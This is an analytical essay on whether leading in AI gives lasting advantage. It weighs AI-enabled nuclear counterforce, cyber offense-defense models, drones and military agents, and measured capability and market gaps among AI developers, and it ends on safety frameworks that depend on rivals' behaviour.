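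FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) estimates that interceptors in orbit would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the threat, and that the owner would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. It also concludes that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. Making the interceptors cheaper would not necessarily overcome those countermeasures.

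Missile defense also gets harder as both sides add missiles and interceptors. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If an enemy launched 11 missiles and the United States fired four interceptors at each, it would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors fail independently. In a simple model from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), the number of missiles that get through grows in proportion to the number launched, even if the defender adds interceptors at the same rate. With 1,100 missiles and 4,400 interceptors, about 45 missiles would get through.

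### Why an attacker could not be sure

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI could not give a state much confidence in a disarming strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work at nearly the same time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can learn from each day's mistakes.

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only 33 percent. If AI raises the chance for each to 99.9 percent, the overall chance rises to 90 percent. The attacker could not tell whether its chance for each target was 99 or 99.9 percent without attacking. The failures might also be connected, since if the attacker is wrong about how submarines hide, it could miss several of them.

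Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks better sensors would not remove this uncertainty. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book, explains his two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and an analyst needs some theory from outside the data to decide what to ignore. Second, combining more data takes more computation, and the amount needed can grow faster than the supply of computing power, so some calculations may take too long to be useful to a military planner.

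Lin accepts most of this but points out that the result about computation applies to the hardest cases. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and approximate answers often need far less computing. This helps less in a disarming strike than in an ordinary battle. An approximate answer might miss one submarine in ten, and that one could carry as many as 200 warheads. The victim can also try to create hard cases. Still, Fearon's argument about testing is stronger because it does not need the unproved assumptions about which problems are hard that arguments about computational limits usually depend on.

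### Hiding, decoys and other means of delivery

The victim would develop countermeasures as its rival learned to find its weapons. Lin adds that the victim knows its own forces best, so it can test these countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what they are. Geist expects AI to be especially useful for deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* borrows his phrase to suggest that AI could be a "fog of war machine" instead of a way to see everything.

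Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed the parts of a nuclear arsenal in a March 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. They said AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to look for submarines. But the oceans are huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A state can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

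Mobile launchers seem easier to find, because states already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI is good at analyzing images. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, which leaves them exposed to a surprise strike. Both countries could easily reduce this weakness by keeping the launchers on the road more. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald concludes that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them in the near future.

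States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests a state facing a near-perfect missile defense could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. If AI made the oceans transparent, some states could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

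Finally, an attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks AI would be most likely to threaten command networks through cyberattacks, which might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed. These networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and the attacker could not rehearse on them without risking discovery. Even disabling them might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

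### A strike that only partly succeeds

Leaders may value an attack that destroys most, but not all, of a rival's weapons. Winter-Levy explains that American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academic strategists, however, think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States.

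If that view is right, AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. Suppose a state would lose 20 cities if it struck first and 40 if it struck second. On the measure that Kent and colleagues developed during the Cold War, striking first has the lower expected loss only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 50 percent. If AI reduces the loss from striking first to two cities, the threshold falls to 5 percent. The rival would then expect to lose most of its weapons if it waited, so it too would have more reason to strike early.

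Fearon thinks a somewhat better chance of success is unlikely to lead leaders to plan an attack. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

The danger also depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy gives the example of the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike. A rival might not notice that an AI system had become much better at interpreting data the United States already had, whereas it would notice thousands of new satellites. However, a secret advantage would be hard to use for threats, because revealing it would prompt the rival to move or disguise its weapons.

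Countermeasures have risks too. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces might let junior officers decide when to fire. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident they can retaliate. If so, making a rival more confident that it can retaliate would also reduce its haste to deploy AI.

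There is little direct evidence about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. States have tracked some submarines, built some missile interceptors and designed weapons to evade those interceptors, but claims that AI could or could not enable a disarming strike are inferences. The evidence favors Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that retaliatory forces will probably survive, though they make an exception for very fast AI progress, which could leave a rival too little time to respond.

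### Military superiority and political results

A state might win a war and still not get what it wanted from it. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to establish its preferred governments in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. He thinks AI might make this harder, because people who suspected that the occupier's messages were AI propaganda would resist more strongly.

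Nuclear weapons limit the value of superiority in another way. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. AI that improved only the army would do little to change this.

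Unlike the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which had ambitious goals, the Gulf War of 1991 was fought only to restore the Kuwaiti government that Iraq had removed. American precision weapons and surveillance helped a coalition expel Iraq's army from Kuwait after 100 hours of ground fighting. Military superiority produced the political result because the goal was limited. A lead in military AI would probably be most useful for similarly limited aims against states without nuclear weapons.

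### Cyberattacks and undiscovered flaws

Many cyberattacks depend on a software flaw that the defender does not know about. Attackers and defenders both look for these flaws, so AI that finds them can help either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens if both sides put more effort into the search.

In one model, the defender's software has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it.

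| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker gains at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once the defender has found more than half, further searching leaves the attacker fewer to use. Equal growth in investment can therefore favor attack at first and defense later.

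The model also shows the value of having a tool first. Suppose each side finds 10 flaws without AI and 50 with it. If only the attacker has the AI, the attacker will know 45 flaws that the defender does not. That number falls to 5 if only the defender has the AI, and is 25 once both have it. A defender who used a head start to find 90 flaws before the attacker got the AI could keep the number at 5.

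Real defenders would do worse than this if they were slow to repair the flaws they found, or if new software kept adding more. They would do better if similar AI tools tended to find the same flaws, because the attacker would then know of fewer flaws that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation uncertain.

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives three reasons why AI might favor attackers, although it concludes that AI has helped defenders more so far. First, the best AI is expensive to run, and a defender has to protect every system while an attacker can concentrate on a few. Second, AI might carry out whole operations without people, which would make large attacks much faster to prepare. Third, attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily, because a failed attack usually hurts the attacker less than a failed defense hurts the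 defender. The argument about expense is weaker for widely used software, since one repair can protect millions of users.

The clearest wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. Many experts expected cyberattacks to be decisive in Russia's 2022 invasion, but the attacks had only a modest effect. CNAS attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack requires. AI could remove much of that delay, so the 2022 invasion is weak evidence about how much cyberattacks would matter in a later war.

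Using AI to prepare cyberattacks faster has mixed effects on the reward for attacking first. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, explains that surprise is valuable in cyberattacks because a warned defender can often block them. AI could leave defenders even less time to respond. But an attacker that could quickly regain access to a network would have less reason to use its access before losing it, or to break into the network during a crisis. Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense.

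### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The program was an attempt to give defenders the advantage of having the capability first.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. An AI that improved only at exploitation would therefore help attackers more than the model of undiscovered flaws suggests, unless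 its developer kept it away from them.

The selected organizations had exclusive access to this class of model only until June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so defenders may have kept part of their advantage. A rival developer that stayed on the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws by about November 2026. That date is an extrapolation, and a strong rival could have been faster.

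Seven months is enough time to repair many important programs, but probably not to update all the old equipment in power stations and hospitals. A model's test results cannot show whether the head start reduced the number of successful attacks. The step from Mythos Preview to a disarming attack on a nuclear power is even larger. Even Pimpale, who thinks such AI could confuse or delay a warning system, doubts that an attacker could take one over outright.

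### Drones and surprise in recent wars

In Fearon's two examples, early adoption of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer territory in Nagorno-Karabakh, and drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. This is consistent with early adoption giving an advantage that either attackers or defenders can use.

Advantages from drones were hard to keep in Ukraine because both sides adapted. Weisiger observes that as drones became more important, the armies invested in jamming and in simple defenses such as nets. Russia then began to guide some drones through optical fiber, which jamming does not affect, and Ukraine was using similar drones within about a year. Weisiger infers that an army with much better AI would also find its advantage hard to keep.

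Surprise still brought large gains against unprotected targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and destroyed or damaged bombers at several airfields. The attack succeeded mainly because it was secret and the aircraft were parked in the open, so it is better evidence for the value of surprise than of AI. It would be difficult to repeat, because Russia could inspect trucks and shelter its aircraft. The attack also did not disarm Russia, which still had its missiles and submarines.

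Large numbers of cheap drones may eventually make surprise attacks on the ground less rewarding. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a front with ten points where an attacker might strike. The attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through, and can send at most one unit of force to each point. If each side has one unit, the attacker can concentrate it at a single point, and 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With three units on each side, 1.2 units break through. With five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, which prevents any breakthrough.

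Drone defenses might follow this pattern because drones can hover over an area and attack one enemy after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Fearon also expects AI to favor defenders on land, but he sees more danger at the start of a war over Taiwan, when China might use AI to find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific before they could respond. The United States could reduce that danger by hiding and dispersing those forces, as it does with nuclear weapons.

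These wars show that drones matter, that surprise works against exposed equipment and that capable opponents adapt. Weapons, tactics and supplies changed at the same time, so the evidence does not isolate how much an army gains when machines make decisions faster. Claims about fully autonomous swarms are still inferred from models and from drones with human pilots.

### AI agents in military planning

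In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) predict that the first military to make good use of AI agents will have an "overwhelmingly decisive" advantage. They expect agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, to revise war plans in seconds instead of days or weeks and to notice an enemy's preparations early enough for commanders to act first. Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, which does business with the Defense Department, as the article discloses. The article offers a forecast and an imagined scenario, but no results from the field.

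The value of faster planning depends on what else takes time. Suppose an army needs three days to plan an operation and twelve to move its troops and supplies. If AI agents made planning instantaneous, they would shorten the operation only from fifteen days to twelve. Planning may take up most of the time in a cyberattack or an exchange of missiles, so faster planning could matter more there.

Good plans can also fail against an enemy that acts unpredictably. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the French and British misjudging where the main attack would come, and a quicker response might have trapped the German army. Weisiger argues that an AI could identify the best gamble in such a situation but could not eliminate the risk.

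Earlier predictions of this sort were too optimistic. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that, in the first quarter of the new century, it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and armies can still hide. The technology behind the prediction was still very useful, as the Gulf War had already shown. AI agents could likewise give a real advantage that isn't decisive.

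A state that strikes first on an AI's warning could also be acting on a false alarm. In the scenario that opens the article by Jensen and colleagues, an agent detects that prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. If a surprise attack comes once in 5,000 weeks, or about a century, and an agent detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of other weeks, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. Human commanders could check each alarm, as Jensen and colleagues intend, but checking would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

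*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for mass, deception, resilience against cyberattacks and "mission command" (letting subordinates decide how to carry out their orders). These uses would help a force keep fighting after an enemy's first strike, so they depend less on acting first.

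Military exercises could test the claim about agents more directly if both sides had agents and one side had several months' more practice with them. Comparing a staff that has agents with one that has none would measure the value of the technology, not the advantage of adopting it first.

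## Measured leads among AI developers and in markets

Businesses have tried going first far more often than armies have, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Around 1980, business schools taught that the first firm in a new market would keep its customers and force its rivals to catch up. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and found it weaker than most people assumed.

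They described three ways a pioneer can gain. It may learn to make the product better or more cheaply than anyone else, and protect what it knows with patents or secrecy. It may take scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, before others want them. Its customers may find it hard to switch once they have learned to use its product. In AI, the equivalents might be a better model, long-term contracts for chips, and customers who have built their software around one developer's model.

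Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's research, sell to customers the pioneer has taught to want the product, and wait to see which design succeeds. A change in technology or taste can make the pioneer's investments worthless, and a pioneer may respond slowly because its old product still makes money. In a later encyclopedia entry, Lieberman added that a technological lead is hard to keep where technology changes quickly, because rivals can surpass the pioneer's version.

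### Counting the pioneers that failed

Several studies in the 1980s found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets. Many used a database that covered only surviving businesses and relied on their own accounts of their history. Fifty-two percent of the firms called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead searched old articles and books to find out who had sold each product first. They studied 50 kinds of product and calculated results for 36.

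| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | more than half |

Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed, which meant that sales under the original brand name had ended. The 19 survivors had an average market share of 19 percent, but the average for all 36 was 10 percent, counting failures as zero. Leaving out the failures therefore nearly doubles the apparent advantage of going first. Mistakes about who was first may explain much of the remaining difference. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

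The early leaders in the table are the firms that had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. They entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Comparing them with pioneers makes following look better than it is, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded, which leaves out every follower that entered and failed. Golder and Tellis removed this bias for pioneers but not for followers.

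A large market share can also be unprofitable. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study by Boulding and Christen that found going first reduced long-term profits on average. In 1997, VanderWerf and Mahon found that 54 of 66 published tests supported a first-mover advantage, but tests that used market share were far more likely to find one. When they excluded those tests and some with other questionable designs, they found no advantage.

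Technological change seems to strongly affect whether pioneers keep their lead. Pioneers of durable goods, such as video recorders, failed 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for pioneers of goods such as detergent. European firms that pioneered second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. A new generation of AI models arrives every few months, so a technical lead in AI should be especially hard to keep.

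### The distance between the best models

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of such leads. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap between two models' scores by that rate converts the gap into time. The table applies this conversion to the highest-scoring model from each of five developers, using data that Epoch AI published in late May 2026.

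| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

Even the order of the top four is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5, and the ranges for the other three American models overlap most of it. Positions also change quickly. By a similar calculation, OpenAI was almost six months behind the trend in September 2024 and ahead of it three months later.

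Most estimates of the American lead over China are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies developed every frontier model during that time, so the United States stayed in first place even though each model's lead was short.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested how far such models trail the best closed ones. The table compares some of their results with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and with Epoch AI's May estimate.

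| What trails the frontier | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These results do not show a clear trend. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. But Epoch AI's overall estimate for open-weight models grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* argues that the gap moves in cycles. One laboratory makes an important discovery and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, an average gap understates a company's lead just after a breakthrough.

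The gap also depends on the task. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks of other abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). At hacking, the same model performed significantly below the newest American models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

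### How to calculate a gap in months

Companies release models every few months, so a follower's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly. Suppose a leader releases models that score 140 in January, 145 in May and 150 in September, and in December a follower releases one that scores 147. The gap is seven months if measured from May, when the leader released the last model that the follower's beats, and three months if measured from September, when the leader first passed 147. A straight line through the leader's scores reaches 147 in late June, which gives a gap of a little over five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit lines.

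Epoch AI's method resembles the one that gives three months. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and it treats the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This threshold favors the open-weight model. Requiring its best estimate to be higher than the older leader's raises the average gap from four months to six. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months, so the same data support estimates from four to seven months.

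All of these measures show how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A company deciding whether to hurry needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, which depends on how fast the follower improves. A follower 8 points behind will reach the leader's present score in about seven months if it gains 14 points a year, five months if it gains 20, and almost ten if it gains 10.

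### Gaps in percent

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent.

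A small percentage lead on an easy test can hide a large difference in ability, because no model can score more than 100 percent. CAISI's results for an American and a Chinese model from April 2026 show how much the measured lead depends on the choice of test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
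| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Someone who averaged the first two tests would find a gap of 3 points, while the last three give an average gap of about 35. CAISI reduces this problem by estimating the difficulty of each task together with the capability of each model. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

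p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A task that every model solves gives little information about which model is better. On CAISI's capability scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. It would solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

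### Public tests and unreleased models

Developers can train a model for the kinds of questions in public tests. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro made the model look about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. CAISI estimated eight months, using a set of tests that included some unpublished ones. CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes bias less likely.

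*How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions may perform worse than the originals.

Even private tests cover only the models that testers can use. Suppose a leader waits four months before releasing each new model, while the follower releases its models immediately. If the released models are seven months apart, the real gap is 11 months. If the follower held its models back longer than the leader did, the gap between released models would overstate the real one. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their best models, as Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview, and that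 its index leaves out models with too few public results.

### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as China's MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

One way to catch up is to copy ideas. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and gossip, and a rival can often work out a method from what a company makes public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. Knowing that the method worked probably helped them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model,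 R1, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is close to a guess.

Copying ideas helps leaders as well as followers. Large companies read the papers of smaller ones and hire their researchers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

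A follower can also learn directly from a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The follower does not need to know how the rival built the model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Google has alleged that someone prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works, Fast Company Middle East reports. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

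Distillation copies some abilities better than others. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 93 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97 percent. On graduate-level science questions it scored 49 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1. Distillation can therefore make a follower look closer to the leader on some benchmarks than it is in general. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

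### What holds followers back

AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training final models, so a company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, although some rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term because China may learn to make advanced chips itself.

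Money also helps developers attract researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Some of what makes a model good does not appear in its answers. Developers improve reasoning by letting a model practice on many tasks, and a follower has to build those tasks and run the practice itself. A company with many customers can also learn from how they use its products, and its rivals cannot access those records.

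The leaders' use of AI in their own research may eventually be the largest obstacle to catching up, because it could widen the gap even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same. CFR suggests this may already be happening. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, has also said the gap with the United States may be widening, although the benchmarks do not clearly show it.

### ChatGPT's early lead

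OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after other companies had already offered chatbots to the public. Meta, for instance, had released BlenderBot 3 that August. By Golder and Tellis's definitions, ChatGPT was an early leader rather than a pioneer. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release.

Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, and had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the general public. Its managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 it announced a competitor called Bard, later renamed Gemini. Google needed only ten weeks to announce a product but years to build a comparable audience. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini. Google was further behind than the difference between these numbers, because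 a monthly count includes people who don't use a service every week. That December, after Google released a strong new model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also declared a code red.

OpenAI's lead among consumers lasted at least three years, much longer than any of its technical leads. Habit and saved conversations may explain part of this. But OpenAI also kept releasing models at or near the frontier, so it is hard to say how many users would have stayed with a much worse product. Google narrowed the gap partly because it could put Gemini into phones and search results. Lieberman recommended this kind of fast following to established firms, which can expand quickly once a market is ready.

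Businesses were less loyal. The table shows shares of companies' spending on language models, as estimated by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

The two companies' own revenue figures also show OpenAI's lead shrinking. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. A year later the figures were more than $20 billion and about $9 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a rate of more than $30 billion, shortly after OpenAI had reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so Anthropic may not have been ahead, but OpenAI's sixfold lead had disappeared in about 15 months.

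### Whether customers switch

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures found that only 11 percent of businesses had changed their AI supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. OpenAI could lose half its market share even though few customers switched, because the market was growing very fast. Switching costs help a company keep its existing customers, but most of the spending in a young market comes later. Suppose total spending rises from 100 to 300 and no existing customer leaves. A company that had half of the original market and wins 15 percent of the new spending ends up with 80 out of 300, or 27 percent.

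Many businesses also buy from several developers at once, so they can move some work to a better or cheaper model without dropping a supplier. The head of Kong, a software company, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged in the second quarter of 2026 because the best models were too expensive. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Both statements are executives' impressions rather than measurements.

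Some of that saving comes from choosing a weaker model, whoever makes it. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. An American company can therefore keep many customers who want a cheaper model by selling a smaller one of its own.

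A developer only a few months behind the frontier can still earn far less than the leader. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI had about $13 billion. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the American frontier in June 2026. That lag is far from the only reason for the difference in revenue. For example, anyone may run Z.ai's open-weight models without paying the company.

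### Who keeps the profits

A company can lead in AI and still lose money, and other companies may profit regardless of who leads. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) divides the industry into infrastructure (chips and data centers), models, and applications built on models. Chip companies have already earned a great deal from the AI boom, but developers of models and applications have a less certain path to profit. A few companies dominate both infrastructure and models, but CNAS is very uncertain how much of the market will go to cheap models that are "good enough".

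If cheap models satisfy most customers, a developer can charge a high price only for tasks that older models cannot do, and only until its rivals catch up. This affects the pressure to hurry, because a short lead is worth less in total than a long one, but each month of delay takes away a larger share of that value. If rivals will match a new model on a fixed date six months away, two months of extra safety testing use up a third of the time in which the developer can charge more. With a five-year lead, the same delay would use up about 3 percent.

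Customers can also influence how much care a developer takes. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a developer that depends on them has a commercial reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when a company makes money by using its AI internally, for instance to target advertisements better. CNAS warns that internal use is harder for outsiders to see and for governments to manage.

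Internal use is also the main reason none of these measurements can show how long a lead in AGI would last. Followers have caught up within months during a period when the leaders sold access to most of their best models. Rivals could learn from each release what was possible and train on the model's answers. A company that developed AGI might earn more by keeping it and using it for its own research. Its rivals would then have much less to copy, and its lead would not appear in any benchmark or market share. The seven months that Chinese developers have typically needed to catch up would be a poor guide to the length of such a lead.

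## What companies and governments do under competition

Companies and governments often say they are rushing because of a rival. Since this shifts the blame to someone else, it is weak evidence by itself that competition caused the rush. A decision with a known date is stronger evidence if the company or government gave something up to make it and would have had little reason to do so without the rival.

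### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding against misuse. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

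OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rivals limits how far its safeguards could fall. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and keep its promise. If the rival had the same rule, it could not go any lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The least careful developer would therefore set the minimum for everyone. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

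Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without any formal adjustment. OpenAI's safety advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promised to announce formal adjustments, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much the risk from rivals' models had influenced an ordinary decision.

OpenAI summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements" when it announced the new framework, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. An exception written in advance may tempt a company to conclude that its rivals are careless so that it can use the exception. But a company that allows itself no exceptions may abandon the whole rule when it becomes burdensome.

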